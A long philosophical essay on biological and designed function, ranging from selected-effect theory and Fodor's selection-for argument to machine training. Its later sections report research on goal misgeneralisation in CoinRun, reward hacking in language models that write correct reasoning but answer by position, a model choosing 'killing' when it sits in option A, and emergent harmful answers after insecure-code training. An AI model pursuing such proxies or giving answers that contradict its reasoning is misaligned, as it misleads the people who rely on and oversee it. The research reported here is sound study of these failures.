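Graham illustrates this with beetles that live among green leaves. Some are green and some brown, and offspring inherit their parents' colour. Birds find the brown ones more easily, so green beetles leave more young, until perhaps all the beetles are green. A green beetle alive today has a copy of its ancestors' colour, that colour hid them from birds, and it spread because it hid them. Camouflage is therefore the colour's function. The break in the hose fails the first and third conditions. So does the colour of the first green beetle, which was useful but did not yet have a function.

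This is the selected-effect theory of function, also called the etiological theory because it defines function by past causes. Wright himself refused to read "because it does Z" as "because things like it did Z before". Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, objects that Wright never explains how an organ's present effects could cause it to be there now.

A trait can lose its function. Some fish in lightless caves still have eyes, though these stopped helping them see long ago. Graham therefore adds a fourth condition, taken from Godfrey-Smith, that the selection for F must have occurred in the recent past. A trait can also gain further functions, as when feathers that first kept animals warm came to help them fly.

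Critics often object that "function" cannot mean "selected effect", because William Harvey discovered the function of the heart in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection. Millikan replies that she is not trying to say what the word means. People could recognise functions before anyone knew what a function is, just as they could recognise water before chemists discovered that it is H2O. This reply is fair, but she must then show that selection does underlie the cases in which we speak of functions.

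### Side effects, failures and normal conditions

By this definition, the heart's purpose is pumping rather than thumping. Earlier hearts did both, but only the pumping helped their owners survive, so there was selection for pumping but only selection of things that thump.

This account also allows for malfunction, which Millikan considers the central problem. On her view, a diseased heart is a heart because it is a copy of earlier hearts, and it is defective because it cannot do what earlier hearts did that led to its existence. Pumping cannot make it a heart, since it may not pump at all. Resemblance to working hearts cannot make it one either, since a piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being one. Calling the diseased heart a borderline case does not explain why it is defective, since a monograph may be a borderline case of a book without being a defective book.

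A blind hawk's eyes are defective because they belong with other hawks' eyes by descent, even though they cannot see. A hexagon formed in sand by the wind has no such lineage, so its unequal sides are not mistakes. Descent gives "supposed to see" a clear sense, though someone may still ask whether it is the sense we wanted.

A theory of malfunction must distinguish a bad eye from bad conditions, since even a healthy eye sees nothing in total darkness. The selected-effect theory takes normal conditions to be like those in which the trait produced the effect that made it spread. Such conditions may be rare. Many mating displays attract no mate, though attracting one is still their function. Millikan points out how hard it is to define normal conditions without history. Suppose we say that a mouse called Amos is disposed to escape from cats "under normal conditions". These cannot be average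 conditions in the universe, which is mostly cold and empty. They cannot be the average conditions of mice, or we could change what is normal for Amos by sending all the other mice into outer space. They also cannot be the best conditions for a mouse, since those would include a world without cats.

The same distinctions apply to designed things, but there they depend on the designer's intentions. The mark a watch leaves on the wrist is a side effect because no designer intended it. A car on a mechanic's lift may be in perfect order while carrying nobody, because its designer meant it to carry people on roads. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga, whose views Graham examines at length, also distinguishes working as designed from doing what the designer intended. In his example, a maker wants a refrigerator to stay at a constant 33°F but designs it so badly that, when it works exactly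 as designed, the temperature inside varies between 70 and 85°F.

Unlike this refrigerator, a trait that gets its function from selection must have worked in some of its bearers. A beetle's colour has the function of hiding it only because that colour hid earlier beetles well enough. The colour may still fail to hide an individual beetle, because the beetle is the wrong shade or the leaves have turned brown. By contrast, Graham notes that many failed inventions have a purpose that nothing of their kind ever fulfilled.

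### One kind of purpose or two

Graham concludes that purposes have two sources, intelligent design and selection. He thinks ordinary words such as "purpose" have a thin meaning that fits both. The long-held assumption that purposes must come from designers was a theory about purposes, not part of the word's meaning, and people held it because designing was the only source they knew. In "Function and Design" (1993), Philip Kitcher goes further and tries to unify the two sources. He holds that a thing's function is what it is designed to do, and that design can come from somebody's intentions or from natural selection.

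The idea is older than Kitcher. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, finds a bolder version in the work of Goblot, a forgotten French philosopher who argued in 1900 that all purpose involves a choice between possibilities. In natural selection, the possibilities are actually tried out, whereas a designer compares them in thought, which is faster and takes fewer resources. In both cases, one possibility is selected because it has an advantage.

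Garson replies that "because of an advantage" means two different things here. When the Reverend Samuel Henshall invented the twist corkscrew in 1795, the first one was for opening bottles, although no twist corkscrew had ever opened one. Henshall made it because of an advantage he expected, while green spread among the beetles because of an advantage it actually gave. A designer also doesn't have to compare alternatives, since an all-knowing God could simply know what to make. Garson thinks Kitcher's theory has the same fault, because Kitcher never explains what single thing "design" could be if it covers both cases. Garson recommends giving up the search for one theory of both kinds of function.

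This is a good objection to Goblot and probably to Kitcher, but not to Graham, who treats design and selection as different processes. Both processes allow us to distinguish intended or selected effects from side effects, working properly from working badly, and suitable conditions from unsuitable ones. This similarity is limited, but it is enough to show that we don't use "purpose" for both eyes and cameras by an accident of language, as we use "bank" for rivers and money.

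Allen and Bekoff, in *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, give another reason not to equate function with design, even within biology. One function of a dog's paws is to scratch fleas, but they would not say that the paws are designed for scratching unless selection has specially modified them for it. "Natural design", as they use the term, requires a history of gradual changes that made the structure better at its job. The camouflage of the green beetles would be a function without natural design if the colour arose in a single mutation and never improved. Allen and Bekoff first suspected that design without a designer could only be a metaphor, but they changed their minds.

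Millikan also wants a single account, but she reaches it by tracing designers' purposes back to selection. She calls what a thing is for its "proper function". Some things have a proper function because they are copies of things that performed it. Others have derived proper functions, which they get from whatever produced them. Roughly, if a device has the function of bringing about F, and in its circumstances normally does so by making a certain item, that item also has the function of bringing about F. Millikan argues that intentions are devices of this kind, and that their functions coincide with what the person consciously intends.

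Henshall's corkscrew had a function even though no earlier corkscrew had opened a bottle. People form intentions because intentions helped their ancestors to get things done. The function of Henshall's intention to open bottles was to get bottles open by means of a corkscrew. The first corkscrew got its function from that intention, so it had the function at once and would have had it even if it had not worked. Millikan mentions the train brake that Christopher Robin calls very good although "it hasn't worked yet", which is a brake whether or not it is a good one.

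On this theory, all purpose ultimately comes from selection, and design is a late and complicated product of it. Henshall's purpose is still his own, and the theory does not say that he was really trying to leave offspring. But the theory depends on whether past selection can explain how an intention comes to be about opening bottles. That is a much stronger claim than that selection gave us brains capable of forming intentions. The evolution of human planning supports the weaker claim but does not establish the stronger one.

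In *Organisms and Artifacts*, Lewens denies that selection gives organisms any special norms. In his view, biologists speak of purposes because organisms look like well-made things and because it is often useful to study them as if they were. He borrows a test case from Mark Bedau. On a dead planet, clay crystals seed new crystals, which inherit their irregularities. One irregularity causes crystals to form small dams, which bring them more of the solution from which they grow, so crystals of this type multiply. All the conditions for selection hold, but we are reluctant to say that the irregularity is there in order to make dams. Lewens thinks this is because crystals are internally organised so that their features cannot change independently enough for selection to build complicated structures, and so they do not remind us of machines.

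This account plausibly explains when people talk about purposes, but it is less clear that it explains when things have them. A defender of selected effects can say that damming is the irregularity's function, and that we are slow to call it a function because so little means-ends fit has built up. Lewens himself prefers to define a biological function as a contribution to fitness, regardless of history, and admits that this will rarely make a practical difference, because what a trait does for its bearers now is nearly always what it did for their recent ancestors.

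The theories differ more visibly where a designer also controls the selection. Lewens imagines a farmer who breeds cows for milk, but whose faulty records show high yields for the cows that give least. He sends the best milkers to the abattoir, and over the generations selection favours cows that give little milk. The farmer's purpose for the cows is still a high yield. Lewens thinks that once we have described both facts, there is nothing left to discover about which function is genuine. Graham could agree and add that the cows' udders have two conflicting purposes.

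### Plantinga's madman

Plantinga thinks that only a designer can give anything a purpose, and he uses this premise to argue for the existence of God. He objects to theories of selected effects by describing a madman like Hitler whose scientists induce a mutation in some of his victims. People born with the mutation see little more than a uniform green, and using their eyes is so painful that they can barely survive. For generations, the madman's followers kill members of the victims' group who lack the mutation before they can have children. The damaged eyes spread because of what they do. The theories therefore seem to imply, absurdly in Plantinga's view, that the eyes function properly when they cause pain and a green blur, and that doctors who try to repair them are interfering with their function.

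Graham first replies that such a harmful mutation would not last. This does not help much, because Plantinga can suppose that charitable people look after the mutants, as he did in a later discussion. Graham's second reply is that Plantinga faces the same awkward result as his opponents. Plantinga allows that a person who reverses a circuit in a refrigerator can turn it into a food warmer, which then works properly by its new plan and badly by its old one. The madman's scientists have likewise redesigned their victims' eyes, so if designers' intentions determine what is proper, these eyes are working properly by their new plan.

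Graham removes the scientists from the story to see what selection alone implies. A burst of radiation causes the mutation, and the killers spare the children who have it because they enjoy watching them suffer. The eyes of these first children malfunction, since they are copies of eyes that spread because they could see, and there has been no selection yet for anything else. After many generations of killing, the eyes acquire the new function of protecting their owners from the killers. Graham accepts this conclusion, holding that a trait can have a protective function even if it also does serious harm. Graham compares the gene that protects against malaria but causes sickle-cell anaemia in children who inherit it from both parents.

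Graham adds that the eyes still malfunction by their old standard, but this is hard to reconcile with his own fourth condition. If the eyes of cave fish are no longer for seeing, then after enough generations the victims' eyes are not either, and they have no current function that they fail to perform.

A case from Michael Tooley suggests that malfunction and harm are different things. If they are, I would be wrong to reject the theory for this reason.

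If a virus destroyed a mechanism in a man's cells that was making him age, his cells would no longer work as selection shaped them to, but he would be healthier. Similarly, the doctors have every reason to give the victims their sight, whatever their eyes are for. The example shows that a selected function does not determine what is good for its owner, so the theory does not explain why blindness is bad for a hawk.

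### A double with no history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a creature physically identical to himself, which philosophers call Swampman. Swampman has something that pumps blood, but this thing is not a copy of any earlier heart, so it has no function on the selected-effect theory.

Millikan accepts this, and adds that when such a double scratches an itch, the scratching has no purpose, and that none of the double's parts could be defective. She compares people who would swear that its heart is for pumping to people who mistake fool's gold for gold. Nothing remotely as complex as a human body has ever come about without the right history, so present organisation is excellent evidence of purpose. But it is not what gives something a purpose, just as turning litmus paper red is not what makes something an acid.

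Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, agrees that an imaginary creature cannot serve as a specimen of a kind that science studies, but finds another use for it. Suppose a student believes that quantum mechanics depends on conscious observers. A teacher can ask her to imagine a physics laboratory that pops into existence in a universe without consciousness. The usual explanations of the laboratory's experiments would succeed just as well there, so consciousness contributes nothing to them. We can use Swampman in the same way to test what a history of selection contributes to our explanations.

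Richmond is concerned with explanations that appeal to mental representations, but the test works for hearts too. A physiologist could explain the double's circulation exactly as she explains anyone else's, which suggests that history is irrelevant to how a heart works. But she could not explain why the double has a heart by saying that its ancestors' hearts pumped blood, because the double has no ancestors. History matters to that explanation, which is the one Wright set out to capture. So Swampman gives us a reason to distinguish how a heart works from why an organism has one, but little reason to abandon the selected-effect answer to the second question.

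The case is more troublesome for Millikan's claim that all purposes go back to selection. Suppose the double cuts a stick to knock down an apple. On her theory the double's intentions have no functions, so the stick is not for anything. For Graham, design is a second source of purpose, so the stick can be for knocking down apples if the double can intend things. On Lewens's definition even the double's heart has a function, since it helps keep the double alive.

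If two such doubles had a child, its heart would be a copy of hearts that had pumped, and would exist partly because those hearts had pumped. The child's heart therefore appears to satisfy Millikan's rough definition, but not Graham's, which also requires that hearts of this type have won out over others.

### Learning by trial and error

The double might not have to wait for children if learning is a form of selection. A rat in a cage sniffs, climbs and scratches, eventually presses a lever that releases food, and then presses it more and more often. None of its ancestors ever saw a lever, but the rat presses now because its own earlier presses brought food. Garson counts Millikan, David Papineau and himself among the philosophers who have allowed that processes other than evolution can create new functions. He requires an actual history in which some items multiplied or lasted when others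 did not, because of an effect they had.

On this view, the function of pressing the lever is to get food. The requirement of a real effect excludes some habits. A pigeon may happen to turn round just before a timer releases grain, and turn round more often afterwards, but turning never brought the grain, so getting grain is not its function. A harmful habit can still have a function. If the lever delivers a drug that ruins the rat's health, the function of pressing it is to deliver the drug.

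Selection also takes place inside the immune system. The body has a vast range of antibodies, and during an infection it makes many copies of those that match. Lewens reports a problem that Mohan Matthen raised. If the same copying took place in a test tube, the antibodies would still have the function of matching their target, although they would be of no use to any organism. Defenders of the selected effects theory have to accept this, but they can do so without much difficulty because the theory never required functions to benefit anybody.

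If a thing can gain a function just by lasting, some of the results are harder to accept. A connection between two nerve cells may survive because of what it does while others wither, and it seems reasonable to give it a function. But waves also sort the pebbles on a beach, and some pebbles stay where they are because they are large. Lewens argues that if selection can give genuine functions to eyes, sorting can give them to stones. His more detailed example is a metal surface on which charged particles, or ions, compete for places, and those that bond most firmly displace the rest. This example has the features that were supposed to mark out real functions: an ion's shape can explain why it is there, an ion that loses its shape and works loose can count as malfunctioning, and a chance change that makes an ion grip better can count as a lucky accident.

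One could require the items to compete with one another. That would exclude the pebbles, which stay or go regardless of their neighbours, but it would let in the ions. Requiring copying, as Graham's first condition does, excludes both. Lewens would call this arbitrary, but copying does affect how an item can malfunction. A hawk's eye can be defective from the start, because it belongs to its type by descent, whether or not it has ever worked. An ion is among the survivors only because it itself gripped the metal, so it can lose that ability but cannot have always lacked it.

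The rat's habit is like the eye in this respect. This morning's press of the lever is one of a series, and it is for getting food even if the lever has jammed and no food comes. The nerve connection is more like the ion, since it has survived through its own performance and is not a copy of anything. An adjustable number in a trained network is also more like the ion, since training alters it repeatedly without copying it.

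## Whether a process without a mind can favour one property over its constant companion

According to the selected-effect theory, hearts are for pumping because there was selection for pumping, while thumping was only a by-product. But every heart that pumped also thumped, so a list of the animals that survived does not show which property mattered. In *Against Darwinism*, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor argues that nothing else about natural selection determines this either. He thinks that favouring one of two properties that always occur together would require either a mind or a certain kind of law, and that no such law exists.

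### A breeder and her zinnias

Fodor imagines a grandmother who breeds zinnias for market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices happen to have the most elaborate roots, so all the plants she keeps have elaborate roots. She may not know or care about this. She is selecting for price and not for roots, because price is what she has in mind when she chooses. She would therefore keep zinnias with short roots if customers began to pay more for them.

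Suppose that in a certain pond all the small dark things that fly past are flies, and that frogs benefit from snapping at them. Did natural selection favour snapping at flies, or snapping at small dark moving things? Every snap at one was a snap at the other, and natural selection has no mind whose intentions could settle the question. Fodor's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Natural selection explains why organisms have a trait only if there can be selection for that trait, and not just selection of the organisms that have it.
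2. When two traits always occur together, selection of organisms with one is also selection of organisms with the other.
3. So if there was selection for only one of them, that must depend on what would have happened if they had come apart.
4. Only two things could settle what would have happened: the intentions of an agent who does the selecting, or laws about which traits win in competition with which.
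5. Natural selection has no intentions, and there are no such laws.
6. So there is no selection for one trait rather than its constant companion, and natural selection cannot explain why organisms have the traits they have.

Fodor argues that there are no such laws, because the value of a trait depends on everything around it. Being green helps an animal hide only if its background is green, and good camouflage may also hide it from its mates. Some animals do well by being large and others by being small. An experimenter could vary one factor and hold the others fixed, but natural selection "can't control for confounding variables".

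Fodor does not doubt that species evolved from common ancestors. He also accepts many evolutionary explanations, provided that we read them as history. A historical explanation does not need a general law. For example, Napoleon may have lost at Waterloo because rain had made the ground too muddy for his cavalry, although no law connects mud with defeat.

This argument is the hardest to dismiss of those for a difference in kind between selection and design. It does not assume that only a mind can turn a future outcome into a cause, so pointing to past outcomes does not answer it. Fodor can grant that ancestral hearts pumped and that their owners lived longer. His objection is that those hearts also thumped, and that the history contains both facts. The grandmother and nature also do much the same thing to a population, since some plants leave seed and others do not. If only she can select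 for price, the difference must lie in her ability to think of price without thinking of roots. A camera's lens could then be for focusing light and not for making the camera heavier, because its makers could think of one without the other, but nothing comparable would be true of the lens in an eye.

### A toy that sorts balls

The usual answer comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who in 1984 distinguished selection *for* a property from selection *of* the things that have it. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes the toy Sober used to explain the difference. It is a cylinder divided into three levels by two layers with holes in them, and the upper layer has the bigger holes. The small balls are all red, the medium ones blue and the large ones yellow. When a child shakes the toy, the red balls end up at the bottom. There has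 been selection of red balls and of small balls, since these are the same balls. But there has been selection only for smallness, because the balls' size let them through the holes and their colour had no effect.

One can check this by asking what other balls would have done. A large red ball would have stayed at the top, and a small green one would have dropped to the bottom. These answers are clear even though the toy has no mind. Likewise, a silent heart that pumped would have kept an animal alive, and a heart that thumped without moving any blood would not. Artiga repeats an example from Goode and Griffiths in which the two properties can hardly occur separately in nature, since a polar bear's coat cannot be warm without being heavy. Still, a warm, light coat would have spread and a heavy coat that was not warm would not have, so there was selection for warmth and not for weight.

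In a footnote, Fodor discusses a similar device, a filter with round holes. It lets through round pebbles, which are all red, and holds back square ones of other colours. He agrees that the filter sorts by shape and not by colour, and says that its structure makes this true. But he thinks it is a poor model of natural selection, because competition is essential to natural selection and the filter would sort a single pebble just as well as a hundred.

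This reply contradicts premise 4 by letting the structure of a mechanism determine which property is selected for. Premise 4 allowed only intentions and laws of selection to do that. Competition doesn't seem to matter either. If the bottom level had room for only ten balls, the small ones would compete for places, and their colour would still make no difference. Nature has mechanisms too. Birds find brown beetles on green leaves because of how birds' eyes work, and this also determines which beetles they would have found if colour had been paired with a different trait.

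Waterloo is also a problem for Fodor's view that historical explanations do not support claims about what would have happened otherwise. All the mud there was presumably brown, but nobody thinks the cavalry failed because the ground was brown. Anyone who says that the mud stopped the horses because it was soft distinguishes the property that stopped them from one that always accompanied it, without relying on a law of battles. A biologist can distinguish the heart's pumping from its thumping in the same way.

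Fodor later expanded his case with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, says their argument starts from the claim that there cannot be selection for just one of two perfectly correlated traits. If selection for a property means that the property caused the outcome, the toy is a simple counterexample to that claim.

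### What the frog snaps at

The appeal to causes works well when one of the two properties has no effect. The frog is a harder case because all the candidate properties had some effect. A leopard frog shoots out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past at the right speed and distance, and it cannot tell a fly from a pellet. Where these frogs evolved, enough of the small dark things were flies. (Frogs eat other prey too, but philosophers usually leave this out.) Some state of the frog's nervous system links the sight to the snap. That state might indicate that there is a fly, that there is food, or only that something small and dark is moving. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these the indeterminacy problem.

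Many philosophers have used Sober's test to decide whether the state that makes a frog snap at a fly indicates flies or small dark dots. If the dark dots had been pellets, the mechanism would not have spread. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a response to red triangles. These philosophers conclude that the state indicates flies. Goode and Griffiths object that the same reasoning also rules out flies. If flies had not been edible, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that was, and if eating had not helped frogs leave offspring, they would have evolved to pursue whatever did. By this reasoning, every such state in every animal indicates only that something good for fitness is present.

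Artiga thinks the test fails here for a simpler reason. It is meant to separate causes from properties that merely accompany them, but all of the fly's relevant properties were causes, so it cannot choose among them. A small ball still drops to the bottom if we change its colour, whereas changing any of the fly's relevant properties changes the outcome for the frog. Frogs would have missed flies that did not look like small dark moving things, and would have starved on flies that did not feed them. To keep using the test, we have to imagine frogs with a different visual system, which makes the answer depend on irrelevant facts. For example, whether today's frogs detect flies or certain proteins would depend on whether other animals with those proteins would have been easy to catch.

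Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, suggests that there is no single right answer and that this does no harm. (A teleosemanticist explains what mental states are about by their history of selection.) The candidate contents form a series, because the frog reacts to small dark moving things in order to catch flies, and catches flies in order to get food. Ruth Millikan prefers food, because the snap does what it evolved to do only if there is food. Karen Neander prefers small dark moving things, because nothing is wrong with a frog that snaps at a pellet. Bergman thinks that each has picked out something real, and that they are arguing about which to call "the content".

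The series has limits, since the state does not indicate pellets, which never helped any frog that snapped at them, and nobody would say that it indicates distant helicopters. Bergman also imagines a talking frog that hears a sentence indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small dark moving thing over there". The frog could still act on it. He originally supported his view by comparing the frog's state with vague words such as "bald", which are useful although they have no sharp boundary. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024) he concludes that vagueness is most likely a different phenomenon, but he still holds that indeterminacy does not make every interpretation correct.

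This seems right about the frog, but it doesn't answer all of Fodor's argument. Where several linked properties all helped, natural selection does not single one out, whereas the grandmother could if someone asked her, though she may not have an answer ready if she has never considered whether she wants high prices or pleased customers. The indeterminacy is also harmless only as long as the dark dots are flies. When an experimenter rolls pellets past a frog and it snaps at them, we have to know which description to use before we can say whether the mechanism is doing its job.

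### A coin at the end of the level

If the grandmother breeds zinnias for price and a neighbour breeds them for roots, they will keep the same plants and get the same flowers as long as the most expensive plants also have the best roots. The grandmother's thoughts about price affect the plants only if she does something that treats the two properties differently.

Engineers who train a machine are in her position. Fodor compares selection with reinforcement, the strengthening of behaviour by reward, and says that neither supports a direct inference from its effects to what it favoured. The standard example in machines comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a figure starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and picks up a coin. Touching the coin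 ended the level and earned a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. They trained a network for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they tested it on levels where the coin lay in a random reachable place.

The network still steered the figure past the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The system keeps its abilities in new circumstances but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

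Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their trained network got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin was often in its path. The network's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, the figure it controlled kept jumping against the right-hand wall although the coin was in plain view behind the figure.

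The engineers had not made a mistake in the reward. They wanted the coin, and they rewarded the coin. But suppose they had rewarded arrival at the right-hand end instead. Let R be the reward they used and R′ this alternative. In the training levels the figure reached the coin and the end together, so

R = R′ at every step of training.

The training procedure uses the reward only as a number. With the same starting values and levels, R′ would therefore have changed every parameter in the same way and produced the same network. The engineers could think of the coin apart from its position, but this distinction could affect the network only through the reward, which did not separate the two. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity and proves in general that training under it may result in goal misgeneralisation.

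Something other than the reward must explain why the network ran right. Langosco and colleagues think that moving right was easier to learn than moving to the coin. They compare the network to human beings, who tend to care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

By Sober's test, training selected for getting the coin, just as the toy selected for smallness. The coin caused the reward and its position did not, since a figure that reached the end of a level without touching a coin would have earned nothing. Yet the resulting network goes to the end of the level. The test identifies the property that the selection process responds to, but the thing selected may respond to another. This cannot happen in Sober's toy, because balls do not respond to anything, whereas frogs and networks do. Only things that nourished the frog helped it to survive, but the frog responds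 to small dark moving things. So a process without a mind can favour one property over its companion and still produce something that responds to the companion.

Further experiments can show what the finished system responds to. In training, the coin had always been at the right, at the end of the level and beside a wall. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, and all 114 times the figure reached it, it went through and kept moving right. Another part of the system, which estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, with no discernible difference whether the coin was there or not. The part that moves the figure had thus come to depend on the rightward direction, and the part that estimates reward had come to depend on the wall.

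The researchers also trained a network to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The engineers' intentions may not have determined which choice was correct until someone raised the question.

### Language models and the letter A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, set up the same problem for language models, which are networks trained to produce text. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into four-option questions. In one version the correct answer was always option A, and in the other it could be any of the four. They used reinforcement learning to train models on one version or the other, rewarding the correct choice, then tested them on 135 new problems with the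 correct answers in random positions.

Every reward was deserved, because A was the right answer each time. But with this training, Llama 3.1-8B solved only 31 per cent of the test problems instead of 82 per cent, when guessing would have solved 25 per cent. It chose A 94 per cent of the time instead of 26 per cent. The larger models of another family, Qwen2.5, mostly went on solving the problems. All these models were small by the standards of 2026. A model that can already solve most of the problems earns nearly all the reward from the start, so the training may do little to push it towards A, but the researchers found that size alone did not predict which models would go on solving the problems.

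Some of the affected models could still do the mathematics. On a question about the price difference between two juice boxes, a Qwen model with three billion parameters correctly worked out 2 dollars, which was option D, and then answered A. A second language model judged the written reasoning and found this kind of mismatch in about 66 per cent of the Qwen model's answers. A stricter check, which only looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, found it in 19 per cent.

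The habit also spread to other questions. Mishra and colleagues asked a smaller Qwen model to choose between earning money by killing people and by honest work. In 50 attempts, it chose killing 84 per cent of the time when killing was option A, and never when killing was option B. After 200 further training steps with shuffled answers, it still chose killing 70 per cent of the time when that was option A. Someone who had seen only the first arrangement might have concluded that the model preferred killing, when it was following the position of the answer.

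Earlier training on documents can also determine which of two companion properties a model follows. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose one of five ships for a trading run. They first trained one copy of a model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies then learned from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. In later tests where the two favoured different ships, the first copy followed the charter in 90 per cent of cases and the second chose profit in 92 per cent.

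The engineers' distinction had therefore reached the models through written descriptions instead, but its influence was fragile. Baines and colleagues repeated the training after replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The copy trained on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about the charter now followed it in only 13 per cent of cases, although its replies in conversation endorsed the charter about as often as before.

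### Noticing a correlation and breaking it

An engineer who notices that the coin is always at the right can move it. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun networks did much better if the coin lay in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels. The coin need not move far, either. Rohin Shah and colleagues report in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that a network trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere. Some cases need a larger change. When Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze, it kept relying on the cheese's location until they let the cheese lie anywhere in quite a large area.

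Engineers can also ask a person which property the system should pursue. Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that owns the method, used a program that examined 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward there. It produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at a typical picture for each and chose the coin. After further training with that reward, the system got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. A version that pursued both candidates, without the person's choice, got it in 65.42 per cent.

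With language models, a one-sentence instruction may be enough to separate two properties that always occur together in training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. But when the researchers put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, and removed it for the test, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals instead removed the capitals and left the Spanish. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so that training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. This presumably depends on Spanish and capitals having appeared separately in the model's earlier training text, whereas the CoinRun network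 was trained only with the coin at the right.

Correlations also break in nature, though nobody breaks them to find out what an animal responds to. Suppose a small, dark, poisonous insect arrives at the pond. Frogs that can tell it from a fly will then leave more young, though this ability gave them no advantage before. Such accidents must have been common over millions of years and in many ponds. Properties that always occur together may therefore be rarer in the history of a species than in a set of training examples, where a single decision can put every coin at the right.

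Engineers can use their advantage only if they notice the correlation. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the adjustments made in training cannot separate what made a task learnable from what merely accompanied it, and that in general nobody knows beforehand what will accompany it. It cites researchers who trained a model to write insecure code. The model also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions about ethics, history and personal matters. This was a surprise, and the researchers discovered it only by questioning the finished model.

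## How selection, engineering and gradient descent differ as ways of searching

Engineers can deliberately break a correlation that would break only by accident under natural selection. Design and natural selection also differ in other ways, and gradient descent resembles natural selection in some of these and design in others.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
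| Does anyone represent the end? | No | Yes, the engineers, but not the means | Yes, and usually the means too |
| Where do changes come from? | Mutations, random with respect to need | A calculation of the slope | Predictions about what will work |
| Can it accept a loss now for a later gain? | Only by accident | Only by accident | Yes, on purpose |
| What changes? | A population | Usually one network | A plan or a prototype |
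| Who sets the measure of success? | Nobody | The engineers | The designer and the users |

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, prefer to call evolution "adaptation" rather than "search", because "search" suggests that somebody already knows or intends what is to be found. Insects, birds and bats all evolved flight, though nobody set their ancestors that problem. Here "search" means only a process that moves from one possible arrangement to another and tends to end up at those that do better by some measure.

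### Two changes that help only together

Suppose a camera maker wants a larger image of distant things. She can use a lens of longer focal length, but then the plate must sit further back. Changing only the lens or only the length of the box would blur the image. She knows this, so she changes both at once.

Living things contain similar cases. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* describes the simplest, in which changes to two touching parts of a protein are each harmful alone but harmless together. Biologists picture fitness as height, and say that a population crosses a valley when it passes through worse arrangements to get from one good arrangement to another. The crossing is most interesting when the new arrangement is better than the old one, as with the camera.

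The first harmful change could spread to the whole population by luck. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, calculate the chance with a standard formula, which *From Bad to Good* credits to the geneticist Motoo Kimura. It applies to a haploid population, one whose members each carry a single copy of their genes. If the population has a constant size N, and a new mutation gives its bearer an advantage s, the mutation eventually becomes universal with probability

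(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

In a population of 1,000, a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage (s = 0.01) has a probability of about 0.02 of taking over. Even a helpful mutation usually disappears, because its first few bearers may die by accident. For a mutation with a 1 per cent disadvantage, the numerator is about −0.02 and the denominator about −485 million, so the probability is about 4 × 10^(−11). In a population of 100, the same harmful mutation would have a probability of about 0.003, because it would need a shorter run of luck. *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* reports that, in a slightly different model too, helpful mutations keep a roughly constant chance of taking over as populations grow, while the chance for harmful ones shrinks exponentially.

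A population can also cross a valley without the first change ever spreading. The harmful mutation lingers in a few individuals, and one of their descendants acquires the second mutation before the line dies out. Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling. Ochs and Desai give the chance that a new bearer of the first mutation will found a line that succeeds in this way. When the first mutation does substantial harm, the chance is approximately

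2 × (rate of the second mutation) × (advantage of the pair) / (harm of the first mutation).

Suppose the first mutation does 1 per cent harm, the pair gives a 5 per cent advantage, and the second mutation occurs in one birth in 100,000. A new copy of the first mutation then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to the pair taking over, more than two million times its chance of taking over by itself. The wait may still be long. If the first mutation is as rare as the second, the pair will need about a million generations to take over in a population of 1,000, and about a thousand in a population of a million.

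Ochs and Desai also consider populations in which a single mutation can help at once but rule out the better pair. Populations of intermediate size are the most likely to take this easier route. Smaller ones more often cross the valley by luck, and larger ones by tunnelling. Ochs and Desai call this the extent of evolutionary "foresight" (their quotation marks), though nothing in the population foresees anything. It depends on population size, mutation rates and selection pressures.

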